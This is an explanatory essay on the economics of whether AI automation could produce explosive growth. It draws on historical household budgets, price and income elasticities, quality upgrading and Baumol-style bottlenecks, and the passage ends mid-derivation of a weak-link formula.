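In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as growth per person of at least ten times the past century's average, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Clancy, an economist, put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20%. He thought "a billion little bottlenecks" would together prevent it, though he didn't expect any single obstacle to be decisive. Besiroglu began with an estimate of 65% and ended with a range of 25–75%.

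Many of these bottlenecks are physical. Most jobs require some physical work, and robots may not be good enough to do it. A robot might also have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice does, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Robots are also expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one, their formula would give growth of only 7% before depreciation, though they expect robots to become much cheaper as production expands.

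Besiroglu replied that investors would concentrate on the remaining tasks, since those would become the most valuable to automate. Clancy answered that this has always been true. Rising wages have rewarded automation for more than a century, and research spending has grown enormously, but growth has stayed near 2%. Besiroglu thought AI would be different because it could take over many tasks at once, without engineers having to redesign each workplace.

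The growth rate depends heavily on how long the transition to full automation takes. If full automation made the world economy 10,000 times larger, growth would average 30% a year over 35 years but only 12% over 80. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30–40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. They base this mainly on how quickly computing power is growing, which is better evidence about automating office work than about automating physical work such as plumbing.

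### Energy, land and factories

Clancy also suggested that the economy could run short of raw materials such as rare earth metals. Besiroglu answered that a material could stop growth only if it was vital, had no substitute and was so scarce that even a huge effort could not increase the supply tenfold. Trammell and Korinek add that rare earths are common in low concentrations, so with enough energy, producers could extract far more.

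Energy and land also leave considerable room for growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up land covers about 1.5% of habitable land. A hundredfold expansion would allow growth of 30% a year for about 17 years, even if production never became more efficient.

Scarce resources could still slow growth long before they ran out. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, growth after full automation settles at the rate of technological progress divided by natural resources' share of income. That share is now below 5%, so technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of more than 20% a year. If resources became scarcer and their share rose to 20%, growth would be only 5%.

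The speed of construction may be a tighter limit. The GATE paper cites evidence that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and start up. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, and argue that AI would only have to help double that peak. But China was adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere and could buy much of its machinery from abroad, which the world as a whole could not do.

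### Regulation

Clancy listed many rules that could delay AI, such as planning permission for buildings, clinical trials for drugs, approval for autonomous aircraft, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Governments would update these rules, but slowly.

Besiroglu accepted that regulation had held back nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but argued that the gains from AI would be far larger, and so would the pressure to remove or evade restrictions. The cost of training a given AI model was also falling by about 60% a year. At that rate it would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in a decade, so controlling who trains AI would take extraordinary surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving, but smugglers still took out machines and blueprints.

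This example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading between countries. It is less relevant to Clancy's rules, most of which restrict how people may use a technology within a country. A government can require a licensed doctor's signature on a prescription without tracking every AI model. Clancy also noticed a circularity in Besiroglu's argument, because the pressure to deregulate would be overwhelming only if AI had already proved enormously valuable despite the other bottlenecks.

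### Research that takes time

Some research cannot go faster no matter how many researchers work on it. Crops need a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. Besiroglu replied that researchers with far more resources could run many experiments at the same time. A company could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy considered this speculative, and neither had evidence on how many experiments could be combined or skipped.

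Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case in which technological progress has a maximum speed, however much effort goes into research. Automating research would then bring progress to that speed sooner but could not push it any higher. This would weaken the feedback from ideas, but machines could still build more machines, because that works even with existing technology. Slow experiments are therefore a better argument against growth that keeps accelerating than against a long period of fast growth.

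Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge another weakness in the case for growth without faster research. Doubling the number of digital workers doesn't add consumers, as doubling the population would, so each person has to consume twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people could consume far more with existing technology, since they live far below the standard of the richest.

Clancy thought that some industries might well make explosive progress. But if people do not want dramatically more of those industries' products, the products become cheap and "no longer count for much of GDP". The machine-replication formula and GATE both leave out this effect because they treat everything the economy produces as a single good.

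## How household budgets changed as goods became cheaper

Food and clothing have already followed the pattern Clancy described, falling from more than half of American households' spending in 1901 to less than a sixth now. Households shifted their spending to housing, transport, health care and other services, partly because food and clothing became cheaper and partly because people became richer. Economists disagree about which mattered more. But falling prices raised total spending on cotton cloth and on lighting for decades before lowering it.

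### American budgets since 1901

In 1901 the average American family had about five members and spent $769 a year. It spent $327 on food, $108 on clothing, $179 on housing and $155 on everything else, according to *100 Years of U.S. Consumer Spending*, a history from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (Dolfman and McSweeney, 2006). In 2025 average household spending was $81,905, according to the bureau's *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026).

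| Share of household spending | 1901 | 2025 | 2025, without pensions and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 42.5% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Clothing | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Housing | 23.3% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| Transport | under "everything else" | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Health care | under "everything else" | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Everything else | 20.2% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The last column leaves out pension contributions and personal insurance, which are closer to saving than to consumption. With or without them, food's share has fallen by about two-thirds and clothing's by about four-fifths. Transport and health care together now take a larger share than all spending outside food, clothing and housing did in 1901.

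Dolfman and McSweeney calculate that the average household's spending in 2003 would have bought more than $2,000 worth of goods at 1901 prices. Food's share was 13.1% by then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food*, so the average household spent about $260 on food at 1901 prices. That was down from $327 in 1901, while spending on everything else had risen from $442 to about $1,740. Families were also smaller, so food spending per person probably rose.

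Food's share of U.S. household spending hardly changed between 2004 and 2024, going from 13.3% to 12.9%, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food accounted for 12.9 percent of U.S. households' expenditures in 2024*. In 2025, 39% of food spending went on food away from home, which pays for cooking and service as well as ingredients. Groceries made up only 7.9% of household spending that year.

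Housing's share of household spending did not follow a steady trend. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was just under 30% in 1960–61, when housing had already overtaken food as the largest item, and more than 37% in 1996–97. Food, clothing and housing together fell from 79.8% of spending in 1901 to 50.1% in 2002–03 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2006), and still made up 49.4% in 2025.

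Dolfman and McSweeney advise caution with comparisons over such a long period, because today's survey includes people who live alone, its methods have improved, and cars have replaced much public transport. They still think the broad changes in budget shares are sound. The health figure understates American spending on health care because it leaves out what employers and governments pay.

### Engel's law and the effect of a price fall

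In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel showed that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. Under Engel's law, food's share falls as income rises, even though richer families spend more on food in total. Food therefore has an income elasticity between zero and one.

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates such elasticities from the spending of urban American households between 1999 and 2010. When an average household's total spending rises by 10%, it spends about 3.7% more on groceries, 8.3% more on manufactured goods and 12% more on services. The paper also covers Indian households between 2007 and 2012. The Indian survey lacks reliable prices, so the paper estimates only how strongly spending on each category responds to income relative to the others, but the pattern is very similar to the American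 one.

As incomes rise, the share of household budgets spent on a category of goods can grow in a poor country and shrink in a rich one. Comin and colleagues estimate that in 2000 the income elasticity of manufactured goods was 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands, so as people got richer, Tanzanians spent a larger share of their budgets on manufactured goods and the Dutch spent a smaller share.

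A fall in a good's price also changes its share of the household budget, and whether that share rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand. For example, a household might spend $100 a week, $40 of it on food, when the price of food halves and other prices stay the same.

| Price elasticity of food | Quantity of food bought | Spending on food | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
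| 0 | unchanged | $20 | $80 |
| 0.5 | 41% more | $28 | $72 |
| 1 | twice as much | $40 | $60 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | $57 | $43 |

Since the household's total spending is $100, the dollar figures are also budget shares. At an elasticity of 0.5, food's share drops from 40% to 28%. At 1.5, it rises to 57%, and the household cuts back on other things to buy more food.

The elasticity also determines how much the household gains from further price falls. If it always buys the same amount of food, the first halving of the price frees $20, the second $10 and the third $5. The total freed can never exceed the $40 it originally spent on food. At an elasticity of one, food keeps its 40% share of the budget, and each halving is worth as much to the household as the one before.

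A price fall affects purchases by raising the household's purchasing power and by leading it to substitute toward the cheaper good. The household's old basket now costs $80 instead of $100, so its $100 budget buys 25% more. If food has an income elasticity of 0.5, this gain in purchasing power alone leads the household to buy about 12% more food. Any further increase comes from substitution, as the household chooses food over things that have become relatively expensive. For a good that takes only 1% of the budget, even a large price fall adds little purchasing power, so nearly all of the response is substitution.

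### Income or prices: the shift from goods to services

The national accounts show that consumer spending has shifted steadily from goods to services. In the United States, goods fell from 60% of consumer spending in 1946 to 34% in 2011, according to *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model* (Boppart, 2013). Over the same period, the price of goods relative to services fell by about 1.6% a year.

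These figures suggest that prices cannot be the whole explanation. The price of services relative to goods nearly tripled between 1946 and 2011. Spending on services also nearly tripled relative to spending on goods, from two-thirds as much to almost twice as much. Consumers were therefore buying about as many services per unit of goods in 2011 as in 1946, or slightly more. If only relative prices had changed, they would have bought fewer, so rising incomes must have raised demand for services relative to goods.

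Boppart measured the effect of income by using 441,779 quarterly spending records to compare rich and poor American households in the same quarter, when they faced much the same prices. A family that has just bought a car looks unusually rich and unusually fond of goods, so Boppart used each household's income to correct for such purchases. Boppart found that when a household's spending rises by 1%, the share it spends on goods falls by about 0.22%, for example from 40% to 39.9%.

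Boppart then calculated how much of the national shift income could explain and attributed the rest to relative prices. Income accounted for 56% of the shift in 1946 and 47% in 2011. Its share fell because cheaper goods also make people richer, and this gain shrinks as goods take up less of the budget. The published version of the paper, Boppart (2014), describes the two effects as "of roughly equal importance". Because the price effect is whatever income doesn't explain, it may also include other influences, such as an ageing population.

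Comin and colleagues give income a much larger role. They used data on 39 countries since the Second World War, with an average of 42 years for each, and divided the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Their equation for services and manufactures has the form:

*log(services spending ÷ manufactures spending) = (1 − σ) × log(relative price of services) + b × log(real income) + constant*

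Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and b measures how much more strongly services respond to income than manufactures do. At the main estimate of σ, 0.57, a 10% rise in the relative price of services raises relative spending on them by about 4%. The estimates for all 39 countries use employment in each sector in place of spending, because the two are proportional in the model.

Prices and incomes often moved together. When Comin and colleagues credit all of this overlap to prices, price changes explain 27% of the changes in services employment relative to manufacturing within countries, and only 2% of the changes in agriculture. Income explains the other 73% of the shift towards services and 98% of the shift away from agriculture. These are percentages of what their model predicts, and its predictions for services capture only 57% of the actual variation, including permanent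 differences between countries.

The gap between the two studies comes partly from their equations. In Boppart's equation, the price elasticity of services declines as the economy grows, which gives prices more explanatory power. Comin and colleagues generated artificial data from their own equation and found that analyzing it with Boppart's made the role of prices four times as large. This test shows how much the choice of equation matters, but it can't show which equation is right because the artificial data came from theirs. They also report that their equation fits the real data from the 39 countries better.

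Whether income or relative prices matter more for the shift towards services affects what to expect from AI. Since 1946, richer people have favoured services, and services have become more expensive relative to goods, so rising incomes and changing prices have both pushed spending towards services. AI could make many services cheap as well. If income matters most, people would probably keep moving their spending towards services, including those that AI provides. If relative prices matter most, the shift could slow or reverse once services stopped becoming relatively more expensive.

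### Cotton cloth, steel and cars

Broad categories can hide large changes in demand for a single product. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) reports that labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Because demand grew faster than productivity, the mills needed more workers. By the late twentieth century, employment was falling instead. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of that decline.

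Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated the price elasticity of demand for three products at the beginning and end of long historical records:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 1% fall in the price of cotton cloth thus raised purchases by about 2% in 1810 and by almost nothing in 1995.

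Bessen explains this with an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote in 1844 that the value people place on a good depends on how they use it. People will pay a high price for the cloth in their first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. They buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price.

Suppose the values of a yard of cloth in its possible uses follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1, so that many uses are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The fraction of uses worth more than a price *p* is then e^(−*p*), and the price elasticity of demand at that price is *p*.

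- At $3 a yard, people buy cloth for 5% of the possible uses, and the elasticity is 3. Spending is 15 cents per potential yard.
- At $1, they buy for 37% of the uses, and the elasticity is 1. Spending reaches its maximum of 37 cents.
- At 10 cents, they buy for 90% of the uses, and the elasticity is 0.1. Spending falls to 9 cents.

Bessen's estimates use a lognormal distribution, but the elasticity also falls from above one to below one if the values follow a normal, exponential or uniform distribution.

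Engel's law alone cannot explain the early boom. If cloth had always been a necessity with an income elasticity below one, its consumption would not have grown so much faster than incomes. Bessen objects to another theory, that people satisfy one want and then move on to the next as their incomes allow, because the booms followed particular inventions: the power loom in American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose 30-fold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell roughly a thousandfold.

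The exact elasticities are less certain than the general pattern. Bessen predicts demand from labour productivity alone, so some of the effect attributed to falling prices may come from higher incomes. The model also leaves out substitutes such as synthetic fibres, and new products that add to demand for a material. The very high figure for cars in 1910 comes from the edge of the data, where estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution.

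Bessen expects AI to expand some industries and shrink others, depending on how much unmet demand each one has. Between 1984 and 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses in American manufacturing but with a slight rise in employment in other industries. This would make sense if people still wanted much more of many services but already had nearly all the manufactured goods they wanted.

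### Lighting in Britain

The record for lighting is even longer. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates what Britons paid for light itself by combining the prices of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity with the efficiency of lamps. The first two columns of figures below come from that paper, in 2000 prices, and the last two are calculated from those figures and average incomes.

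| | Price of a million lumen-hours | Use per person, thousand lumen-hours | Spending per person | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

A wax candle gives about 13 lumen-hours of light in an hour. In 1800, the average person used about as much light each day as one candle gives in 14 minutes. By 2000, the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give when left on day and night.

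The share of income spent on light roughly quadrupled between 1800 and 1850, even though the price of light fell by two-thirds. The share stayed near 2% until 1900, then fell by nine-tenths during the twentieth century. If it had stayed constant in each century, use of light would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth and about 500-fold in the twentieth. Use actually rose about 230-fold and 50-fold.

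Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, reached 1.7 in the 1860s and has been below one since about 1900. The income elasticity rose above 3 in the 1880s and 1890s and was only 0.3 by 2000. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) describes a similar rise and fall in the income elasticity of British demand for energy services in general.

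New ways of getting light help explain the boom. Gas companies reached every town of more than 10,000 people by 1826. Kerosene lamps later brought cheap light to poorer families, and in the 1890s coin-operated meters let many of them use gas. Enough light also let people work, study and socialise at night, which made light more valuable. By 1950 these activities were ordinary, and further price falls had much less effect.

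Fouquet and Pearson warn that their elasticities could be artefacts of the method. They estimated elasticities over moving 50-year periods and excluded the income elasticities for some periods around 1850–70 because these were large and negative. But the contrast between the two centuries also appears in the raw prices and quantities, so it does not depend on these estimates.

Judging by the British experience, AI could make some products much cheaper and still raise their share of spending for a while. How long this lasts depends partly on how fast prices fall. Light took a century to become 32 times cheaper. If prices fell 40% a year, the same change would take about seven years, so demand for a product could go from unmet to nearly satisfied within a decade unless people kept finding new uses for it.

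### Computing's share of output

Information technology's share of US value added stayed between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025, according to a chart by Jones, although a phone now holds 100 million times as many transistors as people could carry in the early 1970s. Jones argues that prices fell fast enough to cancel out most of the growth in the quantity of computing.

Computing's fairly stable share means that spending on it has grown about as fast as the economy. Buyers have found enough new uses to keep that share from falling as cotton cloth's did, but not enough to make computing a large part of output. At a share of 4%, a 20% rise in the quantity of computing adds only 0.8 percentage points to real growth. Value added understates computing's importance, however, because it leaves out imported devices and because much of the benefit appears in the output of other industries that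 use computers.

### Leisure, policy and scarcity

People have used some of their higher productivity to work less rather than buy more. Jones calls this a natural and good result of getting richer. Free time does not appear in household budgets or in GDP. If workers produce twice as much per hour and cut their hours by a fifth, output rises by 60% instead of doubling. After full automation, shorter hours would matter much less for growth, because machines could keep producing while people rested.

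The share of spending that goes to a good or service can rise even when people don't want more of it. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that housing and health care both took a larger share of American budgets in 2024 than in 2004. In cities where land is scarce or planning rules limit construction, higher incomes push up rents more than they increase the amount of housing. If rents rise by 10% and tenants rent 3% less space, their spending on housing still goes up by nearly 7%.

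Policy has similar effects in health care. Public insurance and subsidies raise demand, while licensing rules limit who can provide treatment. Boppart and Comin and colleagues both count housing and health care as services, so part of the shift toward services they measure may come from restricted supply. If AI and robots made building and medical care much cheaper, and governments allowed supply to grow, the shares of spending that go to housing and health care might fall as food's share did.

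## Spending the savings on better versions of the same goods

When a good becomes cheaper, a household can buy more units of it, buy a better version, or spend the money on something else. Households often reach a limit on how many units they want first. Few families want a second washing machine, but many would like a quieter one. Quality upgrading means buying a better, more expensive version of a good instead of more units of it.

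Suppose a basic washing machine falls in price from $600 to $300, and a better model from $1,000 to $500. A family that used to buy the basic model now buys the better one and spends 17% less than before. It still owns one machine, but at the old prices that machine is worth $1,000 instead of $600, so the family's real purchases have grown by 67%. Upgrading can therefore keep real GDP growing after people have all the units they want, provided that price indexes account for the improvement in quality.

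### What richer households pay

Bils and Klenow (2001), in *Quantifying Quality Growth*, estimated how strongly the demand for quality rises with income. They studied 66 durable goods that American households bought between 1980 and 1996, from cars and sofas to microwave ovens. For each good, they compared the prices households paid with those households' spending on nondurables such as food, a rough guide to how well off they were. They treated a higher price as a sign of higher quality.

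In the working-paper version, Bils and Klenow (2000) report results that imply a household with 10% higher nondurable spending pays about 7.5% more for the same kind of good. For cars the difference is about 10%, and for vacuum cleaners it is 2.5% or less. Richer households also buy more units, but on average 56% of the extra money they spend on these goods goes to quality. That share ranges from 23% for microwave ovens to 74% for trucks.

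If households behave the same way as they grow richer over time, the average price they pay should rise fastest for goods like cars, where the rich pay much more than the poor. This is what happened across the 66 goods, with a correlation of 0.51. Cars and vacuum cleaners illustrate the difference:

| Average yearly change, relative to the price of nondurables | Cars | Vacuum cleaners |
|---|---|---|
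| Average price that buyers paid | +1.75% | −1.59% |
| Official price index | −0.35% | −1.46% |

The official price index rose faster for goods with more upgrading, although it is meant to rise only when the same quality costs more. This suggests that the Bureau of Labor Statistics mistook some of the upgrading for inflation. Bils and Klenow estimate that it counted about 60% of quality growth as inflation. The bureau had recognised improvements worth about 1.5% a year. If those were the other 40%, quality grew by 3.7% a year, and official inflation for these goods was 2.2 percentage points too high.

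The 2.2-point estimate is uncertain. The method assumes that goods with a steep price difference between rich and poor buyers did not also have faster true inflation. If manufacturers found it harder to cut the cost of cars than of vacuum cleaners, some of the apparent upgrading was a real price rise. Leaving out five goods with unusual price changes lowers the missed part to 1.3 points. After allowing for sampling error, Bils and Klenow are confident only that the missed part was at least about 0.8 points.

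*Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods*, a later study by Bils, supports the view that buyers want the improvements. Bils found that buyers of cars, televisions and other electronics moved to newer models even though these cost more. According to the NBER's summary of the study, the quality of durable goods grew by at least 5.8% a year.

### New homes

New American homes grew for four decades, although housing did not become cheap. The median new single-family home had 1,525 square feet of floor space in 1973, according to Business Insider's *America's houses are getting bigger*, and a record 2,467 in 2015, according to Demo Memo's *Forty Years of Bigger Houses* (2018). That is a rise of 62%, or just over 1% a year. Best in American Living's *How New Homes Have Changed* reports that between 1975 and 2015, the share of new homes with air conditioning also rose, from 46% to 93%,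 and the share with at least two and a half bathrooms rose from 20% to 67%. Families could afford this partly because they were spending a smaller share of their budgets on food and clothing.

Older homes improved as well. *Home Sweet Home*, a Census Bureau brief on all occupied housing, shows that the share of homes with central air conditioning rose from 17% in 1973 to 44% in 1993, and the share with more than one bathroom rose from 31% to 53%. Nearly every home already had a complete kitchen and plumbing in 1973, so those features could hardly spread further. Nearly all new homes now have air conditioning too. Upgrading can continue only if builders keep finding other features that people want.

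New homes have become smaller since 2015. The Census Bureau's *Highlights of 2025 Characteristics of New Housing* reports a median of 2,142 square feet in 2025, which is 13% below the record. *Single-Family Home Size Continues to Decline* (2026), from the National Association of Home Builders, attributes the decline to worsening affordability. Buyers cut back on quality when it becomes expensive, much as they cut back on the number of units they buy.

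### Cars

Cars have become more powerful, larger and more efficient at the same time. The average new American vehicle of model year 2024 had 258 horsepower, weighed 4,354 pounds and got 27.2 miles per gallon, according to EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator. EPA's *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975* shows that average horsepower has nearly doubled since 1975 and fuel economy has more than doubled.

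Fuel economy would have risen further if people had kept buying the same types of vehicle. Instead, they moved from sedans, which now average 33.5 miles per gallon, to large SUVs, which average 25.7 and now make up half of production. Drivers have in effect used part of the saving on fuel to run bigger vehicles, although fuel prices and regulations also influenced what manufacturers sold.

In October 2026 the average buyer of a compact car paid about $28,000, while the average buyer of a full-size pickup truck paid $67,912, according to *Average New Car Price Hits New Record High* (Woodard, 2026). The average across all new vehicles was a record $51,109, according to *New Vehicle Prices Hit Record High In October* (KFBK News Radio, 2026). Kelley Blue Book (2026), which tracks car prices, credited strong sales of SUVs and pickups for an earlier record of $50,326 in December 2025. But general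 inflation and higher production costs also raise prices, so record prices are weaker evidence of upgrading than the changes in the vehicles themselves.

### Restaurant meals and air travel

People can eat only so many meals, but they can pay someone else to cook and serve them. The price of a meal then depends heavily on the service. *Trading Down and the Business Cycle* (Jaimovich, Rebelo and Wong, 2018) reports that in 2013 the average dinner cost $6.50 at an American fast-food restaurant, $11.20 at a midscale one and $14.90 at a casual-dining one. The paper's figures for 2007 also imply that restaurants employed about 20 people per $1 million of sales, while grocery stores employed about four.

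Switching from home cooking to restaurants raises GDP by more than it raises the amount of cooking, because GDP leaves out unpaid work at home. If a family replaces a dinner made from $12 of groceries with a similar one for $50 at a restaurant, GDP rises by $38, although somebody cooked dinner in both cases. So some of the growth from this kind of upgrading is work that has moved from the home into the market.

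Households also switch back to cheaper versions when money is short. Between 2007 and 2012, a period that includes the Great Recession, fast-food outlets' share of restaurant sales rose from 57.7% to 60.0%, and every other type of restaurant lost share.

Many air travelers have chosen cheaper tickets over better service. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, low-cost carriers grew by selling seats with few extras, and the older airlines cut legroom and free meals in economy class. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, but too few passengers would pay for the speed, and it stopped flying in 2003. This is probably because most people wanted to travel much more than they had, so a second holiday was worth more to them than a wider seat on the first. People seem to spend their savings on quality mainly once they have enough of the good itself.

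### Whether the demand for quality runs out

Bils and Klenow looked for a level of spending above which households stop paying more for quality, and they found no clear sign of one. But 88% of their observations fall between about 0.6 and 1.65 times average spending, so their data are thin outside that range. If everyone's spending grew by 30% a year, the average household would pass the top of the range within two years. We can only guess whether people would keep upgrading at ten times today's incomes.

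Upgrading probably slowed the shift of spending from goods to services after 1946, but it did not stop it.

### Better versions and the demand for labour

Better versions of a good tend to take more work to produce and sell. Jaimovich, Rebelo and Wong sorted American retail and restaurant chains into three price tiers, mostly using customers' price ratings on the review site Yelp. They took each company's sales and number of employees from its financial reports. For manufacturers, they ranked products by the confidential prices used to calculate the official producer price index.

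| Workers per $1 million of sales, 2007 | Low price | Middle | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery stores | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Restaurants | 15.6 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| Clothing stores | 7.6 | 9.4 | 16.5 |
| Home furnishings and appliances | 4.4 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| General merchandise stores | 3.7 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| All five | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

When $1 million of sales moves from a middle-priced store to a cheap one, about three jobs disappear. Between 2007 and 2012, the cheap tier's share of sales in the five retail and restaurant sectors rose from 35% to 42%. Employment in those sectors fell by 3.4%, and Jaimovich and colleagues calculate that it would have fallen by only 0.4% if each tier had kept its share. Manufacturing employment fell by 8.6%, and by the same calculation it would have fallen by 3.9%.

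These accounting results assume that each tier would have needed just as many workers per dollar if customers had not moved, and that price is a good guide to quality. Customers had also begun moving to cheap stores before the recession, so falling incomes did not cause all of the shift.

The same reasoning implies that rising incomes create jobs, and *Trading Up and the Skill Premium* (Jaimovich, Rebelo and colleagues, 2020) adds that rising incomes favour skilled workers. Households spend more on high-quality goods as they get richer, and those goods use more skilled labour than low-quality ones. This may help explain why the pay gap between skilled and other workers has widened. The usual explanation is that new technology favours skilled workers, but technology would have had to shift in their favour implausibly fast to widen the gap this much alone. When the model includes trading up,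 a slower shift is enough. The model's fit to past wages is evidence that trading up could have widened the gap, but it does not prove that it did.

If buyers keep moving to versions that take more human work, automation will reduce the need for workers by less than it otherwise would. But the tiers differ too little in how many workers they need for this to matter much on its own. If every customer in the five sectors had bought from the high-price tier in 2007, the number of workers per dollar of sales would have been about 30% higher. If AI had then halved the workers needed in each tier, that number would still have been about a third lower than it actually was.

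Upgrading would matter more if the better versions were also harder to automate, and the same data provide weak evidence that they are. Between 2007 and 2012, workers per dollar of sales fell by about 14% in the low-price tier, 8% in the middle and 5% at the top. Inflation explains some of the fall in every tier. The gap between tiers could mean that cheap chains found it easier to save labour, but five years of data from a changing set of companies can't establish that.

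### If AI also makes the better versions

The effect of AI depends on which part of a better version still needs people. Suppose a basic suit costs $100, of which $90 pays for work that AI and robots can take over and $10 for work that only people can do. A tailored suit costs $300, split evenly between the two kinds of work. Automation then cuts the cost of the work that AI and robots can do by 90%.

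| | Basic suit | Tailored suit | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 | $300 | 3.0 |
| After partial automation | $19 | $165 | 8.7 |
| After full automation | $10 | $30 | 3.0 |

After partial automation, human work makes up 91% of the price of a tailored suit, up from half. Customers who upgrade are spending almost entirely on what machines can't do, and the output of tailored suits can grow only as fast as the number of tailors and their productivity allow. In the last row, machines also measure and fit the customer at a tenth of the old cost. The tailored suit then costs less than a third of what the basic one used to, and human labour no longer limits how many people can have one. It would still be a limit for customers who want a suit because a person made it.

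The model in *Trading Down and the Business Cycle* leads to the same conclusion. It describes the output of consumer goods as:

*output = A × [α × (labour ÷ quality)^ρ + (1 − α) × capital^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here A is productivity, α sets the importance of labour, and ρ sets how easily capital can replace it. Because the formula divides labour by quality, doubling the quality of the same number of goods takes twice the labour if capital stays the same. With human workers, this makes upgrading expensive. If machines can do everything that counts as labour in the formula, investment can double the labour too.

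AI may be able to do skilled work such as engineering and design before it can wait at tables or fit a suit. In that case, upgrading to better-designed products, which may need more engineers and designers, would move spending towards work that AI does well, while upgrading to more personal service would move it away from such work.

The comparison between price tiers also covers only one moment, whereas over time technology can make a good both better and cheaper. In Bils and Klenow's data, the average price people paid for a television fell by 1.7% a year relative to nondurables, while the price of a television of given quality fell by 6.4% a year. The difference implies that the quality of televisions rose by nearly 5% a year.

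Even with AI doing all the work, goods would have to improve far faster than they do now for upgrading alone to produce explosive growth. Car makers redesign a model about every five years, according to the EPA. Bils and Klenow estimate that durable goods improve by an average of 3.7% a year, measured by what buyers will pay for the improvement. At that rate, each redesign is about 20% better than the last. For the real output of cars to grow by 30% a year with no increase in their number, each redesign would have to be nearly four times as good as the one before, or manufacturers would have to redesign their models far more often.

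## How slow-improving tasks hold back total output

When a good becomes cheap and its share of spending falls, the share of something else rises. Often that is something producers struggle to make more efficiently, a pattern called the Baumol effect after the economist William Baumol, who explained it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences keep coming anyway, concerts take up more of total spending.

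The effect can slow total growth even if productivity growth doesn't slow in any industry. Suppose half of all workers make chairs and half cut hair. Each worker can make ten chairs or give ten haircuts a day, and people always want one haircut per chair. Chair makers become 3% more productive every year, while barbers never improve. The economy grows by 1.5% a year at first. After 50 years, a chair maker makes 44 chairs a day, only 19% of workers still make chairs, and growth has fallen to 0.6%. Total output is 63% higher than at the start. It can never more than double, because even if every worker became a barber, there would be only twice as many haircuts.

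William Nordhaus tested this in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008) with data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. In industries with slow productivity growth, prices rose faster and real output grew more slowly than in the rest of the economy. The growing weight of these industries also lowered overall productivity growth. Unlike the buyers in the example, real buyers bought relatively less of what became expensive, but not by enough to avoid the slowdown.

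Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply Baumol's insight to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that go into a single product. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits total output. The economist Michael Kremer made the idea famous in 1993 with the "O-ring theory", named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones gives the example of radiologists. Because they do much besides reading scans, there are more of them today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

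Economists describe weak links with this formula:

*output = (sum over tasks of weight × task output^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, and the formula becomes much simpler. If today's quantities all count as 1, each task's weight equals its share of total costs. Now let the output of some tasks with a combined cost share *s* rise to *x* times its present level, while everything else stays the same:

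*1 ÷ output = s ÷ x + (1 − s)*

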